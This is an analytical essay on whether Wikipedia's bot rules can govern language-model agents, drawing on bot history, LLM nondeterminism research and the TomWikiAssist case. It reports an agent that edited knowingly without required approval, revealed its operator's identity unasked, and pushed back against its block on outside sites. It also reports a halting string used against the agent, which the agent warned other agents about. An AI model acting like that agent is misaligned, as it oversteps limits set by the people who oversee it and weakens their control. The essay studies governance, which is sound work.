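# Whether the rules made for scripted wiki bots can govern language-model agents in shared systems

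## Wikipedia's bots, language-model agents and the rules for bots

A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits the encyclopedia from its own account. The first appeared in 2002, and volunteers on the English-language edition have since developed rules for bots. The operator, the person or organisation that runs a bot and answers for what it does, must get approval for each task, let others watch the bot work before it runs freely, repair whatever it breaks, and accept that other people can stop it.

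In 2026 editors began to find a different kind of automated contributor, the language-model agent. In such a program, a language model (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) chooses a sequence of actions, using tools, to pursue a goal that somebody has described in ordinary language. People now run these agents in many shared systems, where many parties change common material, so the maintainers of code repositories and company documents face much the same problem as Wikipedia's editors. Wikipedia is a good place to study this problem because its rules are public and have been in use for about two decades.

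### How a wiki works

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages. Almost anyone may edit most pages of Wikipedia, and its software, MediaWiki, keeps every version of every page in a page history that shows which account made each change and when. Anyone who objects to an edit can therefore revert it, restoring the earlier version in a few seconds. Editors spot bad edits mainly through recent changes, a running public list of edits across the whole site, and through watchlists, which show edits to the pages each editor has chosen to follow. They argue about disputed edits on talk pages, which every article and every account has.

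Administrators are experienced volunteers whom other editors have given extra powers. They can protect a page, which limits who may edit it, and block an account, which stops it from editing whether or not its owner cooperates. A blocked account can usually still edit its own talk page, where its owner can appeal the block. Bureaucrats, a much smaller group, grant certain account rights, including the one that marks an account as a bot.

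All this means that undoing a bad edit takes about as much effort as making it, as long as somebody notices it and there are enough people to undo it. Automated editing makes both conditions harder to meet.

### What scripted bots do

The older rules developed around scripted bots, programs that make edits by following rules their author wrote, normally for one stated task. An early one, rambot, created most of Wikipedia's articles on American towns, cities and counties by turning United States census data into short articles. According to Wikipedia's information page on bots, technical problems caused by bots creating articles in bulk led to the bot policy and to a restriction on large-scale automatic article creation. Another bot, InternetArchiveBot, looks for links that no longer work and retrieves archived copies of the missing pages.

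Correcting spelling is mostly not a suitable task for a bot, because whether a change is right depends on the sentence around it. Wikipedia's bot dictionary, *Bots/Dictionary*, gives the example of a program that changes every "Dr. Suess" to "Dr. Seuss". It would fix a lot of typing errors, but it would also change the name of a real Dr. Suess, Hans Eduard Suess. The Bot Approvals Group, the volunteers who judge requests to run bots on English Wikipedia, turns down most bots that would make such context-dependent changes without a person checking them.

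Vandalism is the large exception. ClueBot, which started in 2007, used simple rules to identify likely vandalism. Its 2010 successor, ClueBot NG, uses a neural network that its developers trained on past cases. Nobody wrote out its criteria line by line, so it fits the definition of a scripted bot only loosely. Its job can still be stated in a sentence, which is to find and revert edits that look like vandalism. It makes mistakes, and the community has agreed to accept a certain rate of them.

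In March 2025 the information page listed 292 accounts with bot status, more than 400 former bots and 2,742 approved tasks. The site had almost 63 million pages of all kinds. Tasks outnumber bots partly because one account can hold many approvals. AnomieBOT, for example, is best known for adding dates to the maintenance notices at the top of articles, but it also does many other kinds of jobs.

### Why the bar is higher for bots

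The community expects more of bots than of people. According to Wikipedia's bot policy as of May 2024, this is because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they can do severe damage if they malfunction or somebody misuses them.

By custom, a bot makes no more than twenty edits a minute unless it has explicit approval for more. At that rate it could make 28,800 edits in a day, which would take a person 240 hours to check at thirty seconds each.

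The lack of scrutiny is partly by design. Thousands of routine changes would bury everything else in recent changes, a problem editors call flooding, so they use a bot flag. According to Wikipedia's bot dictionary, the term refers both to an account's membership of the "bot" user group, which raises some technical limits, and to a mark on individual edits. Recent changes leaves out marked edits unless the reader asks for them, and editors can also hide them from their watchlists. Because a flagged bot's work is largely hidden, this arrangement is reasonable only if somebody has examined the bot carefully beforehand.

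The Bot Approvals Group reviews requests to run bots. Its members have experience writing and running bots, and they join after a week-long public discussion. For each request, they ask whether the community wants the task done and whether the program does it soundly. They also decide doubtful cases about whether something is a bot or a tool that helps a person edit. A bureaucrat grants the bot flag at the group's request. The group has no authority over how operators behave, which is handled through the ordinary dispute procedures.

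The system has four mechanisms. An operator needs approval for each task and must file a public approval request that states exactly what the bot will do. Before the decision, the bot normally does a short, supervised trial run, making real edits that people then check. The operator is responsible for everything the bot does and must be identifiable on its user page. Finally, people can halt a bot using stop controls, which range from a button that many operators provide on the bot's page to an administrator's block.

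### What is different about an agent

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines an agent as a system that receives a task in natural language and carries out a series of actions whose kind, order and number a language model determines while the system is running. The model reads the task and a record of what has happened so far, then picks an action. Software carries out the action with one of the agent's tools, such as a web request, a database query, a piece of code or an email. The result goes into the record, and the model picks again. Many agents also have a longer-term memory that carries information from one session to the next. The paper calls the whole chain of steps the execution path, which can run from a handful of steps to thousands.

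A dead-link bot opens a page, tests each link, looks for archived copies of the dead ones, swaps the addresses and saves. Anyone who reads its code can tell what kinds of edit it will make. A language-model agent whose operator has told it to improve Wikipedia's coverage of a subject might also begin with dead links. It might then find a paragraph without a source, search the web for one, rewrite the paragraph to fit what it found, start a new article on a related topic, and reply to the person who reverted the rewrite. Each of these is a reasonable interpretation of "improve". The agent may also take different steps the next time it gets the same instruction. Kaptein and colleagues regard this variation as inseparable from the flexibility that makes agents useful.

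Permissions matter more for language-model agents than for scripted bots. On Wikipedia, an account's permissions have always allowed far more than its approval covers. MediaWiki would let an account approved to fix dead links edit nearly any article in any way, and the bot's script is what limits it to the approved task. An agent depends for much of that limit on the instructions in its prompt, and Kaptein and colleagues point out that instructions make a forbidden action less likely without preventing it.

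Operators can restrict a program's permissions, for instance by giving it a login with limited rights. This prevents some actions, but such limits block whole categories of action and take no account of the order in which an agent acts. An agent allowed to read a company's database and send email can leak the data, although neither step looks wrong alone. On a wiki, the permission that matters is permission to edit, and an agent without it is of little use as an editor.

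Agents often act well beyond the site where people encounter them. *TomWikiAssist*, a March 2026 article on The Wikipedian, a blog about Wikipedia, describes an agent that edited under that name and that its operator had built on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. The agent wrote new encyclopedia articles. A script for writing articles would have done only that, but the agent also edited its own user page and posted a complaint about a human editor. After administrators blocked it from its talk page, it published its version of events on an outside blog and on a social network for AI agents.

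### The question and three answers to it

As written, English Wikipedia's rules already cover language-model agents. The bot policy defines a bot as something that makes automated changes without further human decisions once it is launched, and does not specify the technique used. Every bot that edits needs approval, with minor exceptions for test pages and the operator's own pages, and any administrator may block an account that performs automated tasks without approval.

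The community has also added rules about language models since 2024. The main one, a guideline from March 2026, bars text generated by language models from new and existing articles, except for refinements to an editor's own writing (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Because the guideline deals with prose, an agent that repaired links and wrote no sentences would comply with it but would still need approval as a bot.

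Operators of agents have been ignoring the requirement. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, published an investigation into agents run by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the agents had tried to edit pages without the disclosure and approval that bots need.

People ran unapproved bots long before there were agents, so non-compliance is a familiar problem. A harder question is whether the four mechanisms would work for agents even if operators followed them to the letter. The mechanisms developed around programs that were narrow (people could list their possible actions in advance), deterministic (the same input always gave the same output) and auditable (others could establish what they did, by whose authority and why). A mechanism that depended on those properties may fail for agents, but others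 may work unchanged. A block, for example, stops a human vandal's account as well as a bot's, which suggests that it never depended on the bot being simple.

Wikipedia's editors were already arguing about this before the TomWikiAssist affair, in a discussion that opened in mid-February 2026 and had drawn over 140 comments by the time The Wikipedian described it. Some held that the old rules suffice. They pointed to the policy's passage on "bot-like editing", which covers high-speed or large-scale edits that go against consensus or contain errors an attentive person would not make. In a dispute, it does not matter whether a bot, a person with a script or an unaided person made such edits. The edits must stop, or the account may be blocked. This position is appealing because nobody has to prove what is behind an account. One editor remarked that Wikipedia would act against an agent just as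 it would against a human pretending to be one.

Other participants answered that an agent need not edit quickly or in bulk. TomWikiAssist kept to a human pace, and the volunteers who review new articles caught it because they recognised its prose as machine-written. This is a good objection to relying on the "bot-like editing" passage but a weaker one to the policy as a whole, which requires approval at any editing speed. A slow agent without approval breaks the rules from its first edit to an article, though the objection does show that editors may not notice.

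Agents may also pose a more fundamental problem for the old rules, even when their operators are honest. An approval request has to state precisely what the bot will do, but Kaptein and colleagues argue that nobody can verify an agent's behaviour at the design stage, because there is no single behaviour to verify. An operator could describe the agent's goal fully and honestly, and the Bot Approvals Group would still not know what edits it was approving.

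Kaptein and colleagues nevertheless want to keep and refit the older controls, which include instructions, permission limits, content filters and human sign-off. They add a check that runs outside the agent and judges each proposed action, before it takes effect, against everything the agent has done so far. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how many violations such a check would catch is unknown. It also assumes that an organisation runs the agents it wants to govern and can place the check between each agent and its tools. Companies can often do this, but Wikipedia mostly can't, because the agents that edit it run on other people's computers. Wikipedia does have edit filters, which test incoming edits against conditions that editors have set, and since December 2025 one of them has looked for text that a language model may have written. Such a filter checks the submitted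 edit but not the steps that led to it, because those stay with the operator.

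## What the bot rules took for granted: narrow tasks, deterministic behaviour and auditable work

Scripted bots were narrow, deterministic and auditable, and the view that language-model agents break Wikipedia's bot rules rests on the assumption that agents are none of these. People easily confuse each of these properties with a similar one, and how strong the view looks depends on which one a speaker means.

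### The three properties and their neighbours

A narrow task, with few possible actions, can still involve a huge number of edits. In March 2013 a bot called Addbot removed other bots' work from English Wikipedia 146,614 times in about three weeks. Geiger and Halfaker (2017) explain in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* that each article used to contain links to its counterparts in other languages, which became redundant once Wikidata, a central database, held them. Addbot's operator, Adam Shoreland, described the task in two sentences of the approval request. The bot would check whether Wikidata listed an article and, if so, remove the links that Wikidata already had. This was the 32nd task he had applied for on that account, so one account can do many things while each of its tasks stays narrow.

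Addbot's permissions, like those of other bots, were much wider than its task. An agent could instead have narrow permissions and a broad task. For example, if its account can edit only one discussion page but its operator has told it to help anybody who writes there, nobody can list what it will write. The distinction between permissions and tasks matters because a host can enforce permissions with software, whereas approval on Wikipedia covers tasks.

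A deterministic program does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, but it is predictable only if someone who knows about it can tell roughly what it will do. Hash functions, which turn a text into a short string of characters that serves as its fingerprint, are deterministic, but nobody can guess the string without running the function. Rolling a die is the opposite case, because nobody can foresee the exact result but everyone knows it will be a number from one to six.

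A wiki bot's input is the current state of the pages it reads, which people and other bots change all the time. Its operator may therefore be unable to predict what it will do tomorrow, even if the bot is deterministic.

Others can audit a program's work by inspecting its code or its actions. The code covers situations that have not come up yet, while inspecting the actions shows what really happened in those that have, including the effects of bugs that everybody missed in the code. On Wikipedia it is easy to look up what a bot did and who runs it, but harder to establish why it made an edit. That depends largely on the edit summary, a short note attached to each edit.

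Geiger and Halfaker point out that a bot's edit summary contains whatever its developer programmed it to contain, which may not match the edit. In July 2016 a bug in CyberBot II, which added archived copies to references with dead links, made it delete part of the reference instead. Its summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources". Someone auditing only the summaries would have missed the damage, which was obvious in the edits.

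### Why a language model's output varies

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so the output should in theory be deterministic, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. In practice, the same prompt can produce different text even at zero.

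Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this variation in output to the order in which computers add numbers. The order affects the result because computers store numbers with limited precision. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding drops the 0.1. If it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. Companies that run language models process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so the number of other people using the service slightly affects the calculations behind a user's answer. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can decide which one ranks first, and that choice affects all the later text.

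In a 2025 test, researchers sent the same prompt to the large model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers, according to *The Unseen Variable*. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable* adds that the answers matched for the first 102 tokens. When the researchers changed the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical.

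The figure of 80 comes from one prompt and one model, so it does not generalise, but there is other evidence that the variation can matter. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which a model's accuracy on the same tests changed by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports measurements of token probabilities on several kinds of chip, with several models and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for tokens whose probability was close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. Outputs are therefore most likely to differ where several continuations are plausible. For an agent that edits an encyclopedia, those are probably the places that call for judgement, such as deciding whether a source supports a sentence.

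Operators can remove this variation if they accept slower output. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, a program for running language models. The mode slowed the model by about 34% on average, compared with 61.5% for the Thinking Machines version. It also lets users fix the seed, the number that starts the random draw, so that the model repeats its choices even at a higher temperature. But only whoever runs the model can switch on such a mode, so people who rent access to a commercial model depend on the provider. Even with the mode on, an agent that searches the web will find different pages next week, so its output can still change.

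### Two imaginary editors

Suppose an operator has paid for all of this and has an agent that always makes the same edit to the same page, but small changes to a page can completely change what it does. If somebody removes a comma from an article, the agent rewrites the introduction instead of repairing the dead link. This agent is strictly deterministic, but the Bot Approvals Group would be making a serious mistake if it approved it. The group could watch it make fifty perfect edits and learn almost nothing about the fifty-first. Repeating the trial on the same fifty pages would produce the same edits and give the group no new information about how the agent would handle other pages.

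Now imagine a script that picks articles with a random number generator and can do only one thing, which is to change "recieve" to "receive". Nobody, including the operator, can tell which article it will edit next, so it is not deterministic. Fifty edits would nevertheless tell the reviewers nearly everything about it. (It would sometimes spoil a quotation that keeps an old misspelling. Wikipedia's wariness of spelling bots comes from problems like that, and they have nothing to do with the randomness.)

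Wikipedia already tolerates something close to this second case. A double redirect is a forwarding page that leads to another forwarding page, and it appears when someone renames an article that already had forwarding pages. Geiger and Halfaker describe how many bots independently find and fix double redirects, often with the same shared code. Which bot reaches a given page first is largely a matter of chance.

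The bot rules therefore depended on bots handling similar inputs consistently. If two pages are alike in the ways an editor would care about, the bot's handling of them should be too.

Mandl, Mandl and Häusl (2026), in *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes*, formalise part of this idea. They ask which differences between two runs of a model affect later steps, and think it is a mistake to start by asking whether the outputs are identical. They define a function π that keeps only the properties of a result y that later steps rely on. Two results y and y′ are equivalent when π(y) = π(y′). For a coding agent, π might keep the behaviour that tests can check, any new dependencies and the list of changed files, and ignore how the agent wrote the code. For a repaired link, π might keep whether the link now works, whether it leads to the right document and whether anything else on the page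 changed.

A deterministic program makes the same edit every time it is given the same page. The bot rules needed a program to treat relevantly similar pages alike in the ways that matter. This requirement is weaker than determinism because edits can differ in unimportant details, but stronger because it covers pages that are not identical. An agent that always makes the same edit to the same page, but a wildly different one if a comma changes, is deterministic but fails the requirement. A typo-fixer that varies randomly in unimportant details meets the requirement without being deterministic. Mandl and colleagues compare only runs that start from the same point, so their definition does not cover similar pages, and consistency across those is harder to establish for an agent.

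*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) also separates these questions. It treats sensitivity to changed inputs as a problem of robustness, and predictability as whether a system can recognise when it is likely to fail. Scripted bots mostly lacked this ability, but they could manage without it because reviewers could usually work out where a script would go wrong. An agent that reliably stopped when it couldn't handle a page would give reviewers a kind of assurance they never had from bots.

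How consistent real agents are remains uncertain. Mandl and colleagues cite two studies, by Bjarnason and colleagues and by Yagubyan, in which repeated runs of an agent diverged early but did not necessarily end in different results. They also cite an experiment by Dhage on agents doing regulated work. Restricting the agent to a fixed set of states, forcing its choice of tool and checking its output had mixed effects on whether its runs matched. Most configurations became fully reproducible only when the system also checked the agent's plan against a fixed format before letting it use any tools. Constraints can therefore make agents more consistent, but these studies compare repeated runs of the same task, and a trial on Wikipedia has to support conclusions about how the agent will handle pages it has not seen.

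### The argument from lost properties

The case against the old rules has three steps:

1. Each of the rules' mechanisms worked because bots were narrow, deterministic and auditable.
2. Agents lack these properties.
3. Therefore the mechanisms will fail for agents.

The first step contains four claims. Approval worked because an operator could state what the bot would do. Trials worked because the next thousand edits would resemble the first fifty. It was fair to hold operators responsible because they had written, or could at least read, the rules behind a bad edit. Stopping a bot worked because a script has no other way to pursue its task. The first two claims are plausible, but the last two look weaker, since people hold one another responsible for many things that nobody scripted.

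Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the mechanisms might also work without these properties. The argument needs the stronger premise that the mechanisms worked *only* because of them. We can test this against Wikipedia's history, because scripted bots did not always have the properties. For example, nobody wrote out the criteria used by the anti-vandalism bot ClueBot NG.

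Reviewers relied on readable code less than one might expect. Wikipedia's bot policy encourages authors to publish their source code but does not require it. The policy is stricter about bots with administrators' powers because they can do much more damage. It recommends open code for these bots too, and operators who keep the code private must show it to any administrator or member of the Bot Approvals Group who asks. Most of the policy's requirements concern what bots do. Bots must leave informative edit summaries and, except in the most urgent tasks, should run slowly enough for people to review their actions. Addbot's code was public, but its request described the task in plain English, and the group approved it within two days. The group could approve an ordinary bot without any member having read its code.

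There is a good case for making open code compulsory, because somebody who reads a bot's code might spot a fault before it causes a bad edit. The case is weaker for agents, because reviewers would learn much less from their code. It would reveal the agents' instructions, their tools and the loop that passes text to the model and back. This would help reviewers see what the operator asked for and what the agents could reach. It would not show which edits the agents will make, because that depends on the model, and nobody can work out how a model will handle a particular page by reading its billions of parameters. However, reviewers of ordinary bots relied mainly on edits, which agents also leave in the page history.

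### Did scripted bots behave predictably?

*Even good bots fight* (2017), a well-known study of Wikipedia's bots, appears to show that they did not behave as the rules assumed. Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues collected all edits in 13 language editions over roughly the first ten years of Wikipedia, identified 1,549 bots and counted how often bots reverted each other. To find reverts, they computed a digital fingerprint of the whole article after every edit. If a fingerprint matched an earlier one, somebody had restored an earlier version.

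On English Wikipedia, bots reverted other bots an average of 105 times each over the period, compared with 3 times for humans. The average was 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia and 24 on German. Reverts between bots typically came about a month apart and were reciprocated more often than reverts between people. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots interact "as unpredictably and as inefficiently as the humans", and suggested that this was because operators had no formal way to coordinate.

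The averages make the conflict look more dramatic than it was. Bots edit far more than people do, and the study found that a smaller share of their edits are reverts. Most of the reverts came from bots that maintained links between language editions, the same links that Addbot later removed. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe the conflict ended when this work moved to Wikidata in 2013.

Geiger and Halfaker made a more basic objection, that a revert need not be a conflict. Both had edited Wikipedia for over ten years, and Halfaker worked for the Wikimedia Foundation. They gathered 924,945 cases of one bot reverting another in seven language editions between 2001 and 2016, of which 561,936 were in articles. They began by reading individual cases.

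One case involved two bots that Tsvetkova and colleagues had mentioned to journalists. In 2009 an editor renamed the article on relations between Japan and the United States, adding spaces around the dash in the title. Xqbot then updated an old forwarding page to point to the new title. Later that year another editor removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the forwarding page again, restoring its earlier text exactly. By the fingerprint method, this counted as DarknessBot reverting Xqbot, even though both bots were running the same code to do the same job. The only disagreement was between the two editors, over punctuation.

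Geiger and Halfaker then sorted the whole collection of reverts by matching the edit summaries against more than 60 patterns, and checked random samples by hand. Fixing double redirects and maintaining language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts in articles. In about 94% of cases the reverted bot did not revert back, and the median time between an edit and its reversal was 62 days. They estimated that about 0.5% of the reverts were real conflicts between bots, and no more than 4% by their most cautious count.

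The study is not a strict replication, because it covers a longer period and fewer languages. It also relies on edit summaries, which can be wrong, so the researchers checked samples against the edits themselves. Their main point still holds, because cases like DarknessBot's are enough to show that a count of reverts cannot measure conflict.

The real conflicts were few, but they are more useful for testing the argument. Between April 2010 and October 2012, a bot that maintained lists of mathematicians wrote its links in a needlessly long form. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened them, and the next daily update lengthened them again. This happened 41 times, and nobody noticed for more than two years. In 2009 an administrator told one bot to move articles on Super Nintendo games into a renamed category but forgot to update a page that another bot, RussBot, consulted, so RussBot moved them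 all back. The fastest exchange began with faulty edits by CyberBot II. AnomieBOT, whose job included fixing broken references, kept restoring what CyberBot II had removed. The two reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages, including 41 times on a single page in four days.

Each of these bots had a narrow task, and there is no sign that any of them behaved randomly. Reading each approval request on its own would not have revealed the trouble, because it arose when different bots edited the same pages. Language models' answers vary for a similar reason. A server gives the same results for the same set of requests, but no single user knows what the other requests are, just as a bot's operator doesn't know what other operators' bots are about to do. Even if the whole system is deterministic, someone who can see only part of it can't reliably predict its behaviour.

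Wikipedia's rules were enough to handle these surprises. Among the conflicts they examined, Geiger and Halfaker found none that Wikipedians had not already noticed and resolved. People could see the edits, and operators generally answered when somebody complained. CyberBot II's developer switched it off, fixed the bug, switched it back on and wrote a short note about what had gone wrong. Nobody had to foresee these problems for them to be fixed, which is evidence against the first step of the argument.

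Still, determinism probably made the repairs much easier. A bug in a script produces the same mistake wherever the same conditions arise, so the developer can reproduce it, correct it once and search for the other pages it affected. The research itself depended on this regularity: about 60 patterns were enough to sort more than half a million edits because bots attach the same words to the same job thousands of times. If an agent worded each summary afresh, its record would be just as complete but much harder to search. An operator who rewrote the agent's instructions after a mistake also could not be sure that the change had removed the cause. The strongest version of the argument may therefore be about the difficulty of correcting agents more than the difficulty of predicting them.

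### How different is an agent?

The second step, that agents lack the three properties, also needs qualification. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, propose four dimensions for describing agents, each with levels from 0 to 5. They rate several systems, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic, equipped with tools such as browser control. The table uses their levels for Claude and roughly applies their definitions to a dead-link bot, a script that swaps dead links for archived copies.

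| Dimension | What it measures | Dead-link bot | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | How far the system acts without outside direction | A.1 | A.3 |
| Efficacy | How much it can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter | E.2 | E.3 |
| Goal complexity | How far it can break a goal into parts and balance them | GC.2 | GC.4 |
| Generality | How many kinds of task it can do | G.1 | G.3 |

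The autonomy scale does not fit bots well. Level A.1 describes a system that does a single automated task while a person directly oversees everything else. That matches the dead-link bot's narrow range of tasks, but the bot gets less supervision than the level implies, since an approved bot can run for years without anyone deciding on its individual edits. If autonomy means only acting unsupervised, Wikipedia has had highly autonomous editors for two decades.

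Efficacy is also hard to apply to a wiki. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated, physical and "mediated" environments, the last being those where a system affects the world only through people. A wiki is closest to the mediated kind, although a bot's edit takes effect without anyone's help. A bot and an agent with the same kind of account can make the same changes to an article, so the agent's advantage comes mostly from what it can do outside the wiki.

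The clearest differences are in goal complexity and generality. The dead-link bot pursues one goal through a fixed sequence of steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could split a complicated goal into many smaller ones and work across different kinds of task, and current agents are far more capable. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain that complex goals can make oversight harder. When a system's goal is simple, people can compare its output with its instructions, but they may struggle to tell whether it has achieved a goal that involves long-term planning or trade-offs. An editor can check whether a link leads to the right document, but there is no comparable test of whether an agent has improved Wikipedia's coverage of Estonia.

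A system that ranks higher on either of these dimensions is less narrow. None of the four dimensions measures whether a system is deterministic or whether others can audit it, so the framework supports only part of the second step.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also stress that the same model can have very different profiles depending on its surroundings and tools. For example, an operator could write an ordinary script that finds and replaces dead links, and use a language model only to choose which of three archived copies best matches the citation. The model's answer might vary, but the program could only insert one of three addresses, so its profile would be close to that of the old dead-link bot. Mandl and colleagues describe a more extreme design, in which a model writes a program in advance and people check it and then run it deterministically. On Wikipedia this would simply be a scripted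 bot written by a language model.

The second step is therefore true of only some programs that use language models. It is most clearly true when an operator gives an agent a broad goal, general tools and freedom to decide how to pursue that goal, as with TomWikiAssist.

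## Two cases: a declared agent on Wikipedia and undeclared agents on public wikis

Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, which makes AI-based financial modelling software, ran TomWikiAssist using OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model carry out tasks without supervision. Jacobs spoke to 404 Media for *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*, and other outlets have repeated his answers. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that he told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. According to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook* (2026), he did so because "a bunch of important stuff" was missing from Wikipedia and he thought the agent could probably add it decently.

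Jacobs worried that the agent would make mistakes. But after its first few articles, he let it work alone and stopped checking its work closely, according to ForkLog's *AI Agent Protests Wikipedia Ban* (2026). He later said some of its articles were rather strange.

### What TomWikiAssist wrote, and how volunteers noticed

The agent's new articles covered Long Bets (a website for public wagers about the distant future), Constitutional AI (Anthropic's method of training a model with a written set of principles) and scalable oversight (research on supervising AI systems whose work is hard for people to check). It also edited existing pages. Press accounts mention several articles and "a number of edits" but give no total. The agent wrote that it had been "editing at scale", but The Wikipedian described an account working at a human pace. The second description is more plausible for an account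 that left only a handful of articles.

Sources also disagree about when the agent started editing. The Wikipedian and IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) both date its first edits to the first week of March 2026. The agent wrote on its blog that it had been editing "for weeks" before anyone objected, which would mean it started in February. Volunteers flagged its writing on 6 March, so they caught it within days if the March date is right, but took weeks if the agent is right. The March date seems more likely, because only the agent's own account supports the earlier one, and language models often get facts about their own past wrong.

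SecretSpectre, the volunteer who caught the agent, noticed a pattern typical of machine-written text in one of the articles. Other volunteers had already accepted some of the agent's changes, and according to The Wikipedian, the Long Bets article was competent enough to pass a casual review. When SecretSpectre asked, the agent replied that it was an AI. It also added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. TomWikiAssist therefore counts as a declared agent, but according to The Wikipedian, it declared itself only after volunteers had discovered it.

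The agent also wrote that it had no approval as a bot. On its talk page it described carrying on without approval as a plausible reading of the rules, according to IBTimes UK. Malwarebytes reports that it later cited the slow approval process, and in a second blog post it attributed the decision to "motivated reasoning", meaning that it had found arguments for what it was already going to do. These explanations are not reliable evidence of what happened inside the agent, because a model asked to explain an action produces a likely-sounding explanation that may not match the real cause. If they are even roughly right, however, the agent knew about the approval requirement and edited anyway, whereas a scripted bot can run without approval only because its operator neglected to apply.

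Its articles also broke Wikipedia's existing rule against using language models to write new articles from scratch. The wider ban on model-written text followed on 20 March.

### The block and the text string

Accounts of what happened next differ. According to The Wikipedian, an editor posted a string of characters on the agent's talk page. The string triggers a safety feature in Claude and should halt any agent built on it. The agent stopped posting, and Ilyas Lebleu, an administrator (username Chaotic Enby), then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot.

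Less than a week later, Lebleu returned to the talk page and asked, in case the agent was still active, what it had been for. The agent replied at length a day later and gave Jacobs's name, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing other users' real identities. According to The Wikipedian, nobody had asked for the name. *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), the agent's own account, published on 12 March, describes editors arriving to ask who ran it and whether there was a person behind it.

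Lebleu also asked the agent whether Jacobs had told it to edit Wikipedia or it had decided to do so itself. The agent replied that Jacobs had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles, and that he had not reviewed its edits before they went live. This broadly matches what Jacobs told 404 Media.

Another editor wanted to find out who Jacobs was. He asked the agent to identify its operator's accounts on LinkedIn and GitHub, a code-sharing site, and the agent declined. He then emailed the account to ask "Is this Bryan?" and got no answer. He also posted the string again, and this time the agent kept replying. It told the other editors that the string was a prompt injection, text that someone plants where a model will read it in order to change what the model does.

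Everyone agrees that the string failed on the second attempt, but accounts of the first attempt conflict:

- The Wikipedian says that it worked. Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* likewise says that editors used it to neutralise the agent, but the founder of that firm writes The Wikipedian, so this is not a second witness.
- Gizmodo says that the string did not work and does not distinguish between the attempts.
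- The agent wrote that the editor had posted the string twice and that it "doesn't affect my responses".

The agent's silence proves little on its own, since it was blocked soon afterwards and nobody asked it anything for several days. But the editor whom the agent had accused found in the public record of the operator's code that the operator had changed the code between the two attempts. That is consistent with the string having worked once. The agent's statement is consistent with that too if it describes only the agent's condition on the day it wrote the post. If the string did halt the agent, the agent might also have kept no record of why it stopped. The Wikipedian's version is probably right, though nobody has published a test that would settle it.

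### The complaint and the blog posts

After the second attempt, the agent opened a section on its talk page with "Conduct concerns" in the title and accused the editor of breaking three of Wikipedia's rules on behaviour. It cited the civility rule because he had called it a "clanker", a term of abuse for robots. It cited the harassment rule because the string interfered with its ability to take part in a discussion, and the rule on personal attacks because editors had asked who its operator was. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard where editors normally bring such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to consider filing one for it. An administrator then removed its access to the talk page as well.

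The agent continued posting on other sites. *The Interrogation* calls the block "fair" and objects mainly that editors then asked many questions about the agent and few about its edits. It leaves out the conduct complaint. It also argues that talk pages, block appeals and noticeboards all assume somebody who can be reasoned with and who persists between sessions. A program whose operator sets only a direction, it argues, fits none of Wikipedia's roles. The bot policy addresses that last point by holding the operator responsible for everything the program does, however little the operator decided. On Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, the agent warned other agents about the string.

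Accounts differ on how much of this was Jacobs's idea. The Wikipedian describes it as the agent's own reaction to losing its access, and Malwarebytes adds that the agent first waited 48 hours under its own cooling-off rule. But Jacobs told 404 Media that he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience, which Gizmodo took to mean that the agent was performing for its owner. The remark is too vague to support that conclusion. It concerns the writing that followed the dispute, and no account reports that he prompted the conduct complaint. Even a clear suggestion to write a blog post would leave most of the content to the agent. Still, the posts should not be cited as evidence of what an agent does unprompted, because Jacobs may have prompted them.

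Some editors suspected that the agent was really a person playing a joke, but Jacobs's interviews make that unlikely. According to ForkLog, he did not mind the block itself but thought the editors had gone too far in using the string and trying to identify him. "I was surprised how upset some people got", he said in an interview carried by Nieman Lab's *The Weekly Wrap* (2026) on 27 March.

The damage to the encyclopedia was small, but Lebleu worried about what comes next. He told Adair that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day" and cause more disruption than any human editor could, even one using a language model. ForkLog reports that he also considered the editors lucky that this agent had disclosed what it was, because other agents have a reason to hide it.

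### HermeneuticMind

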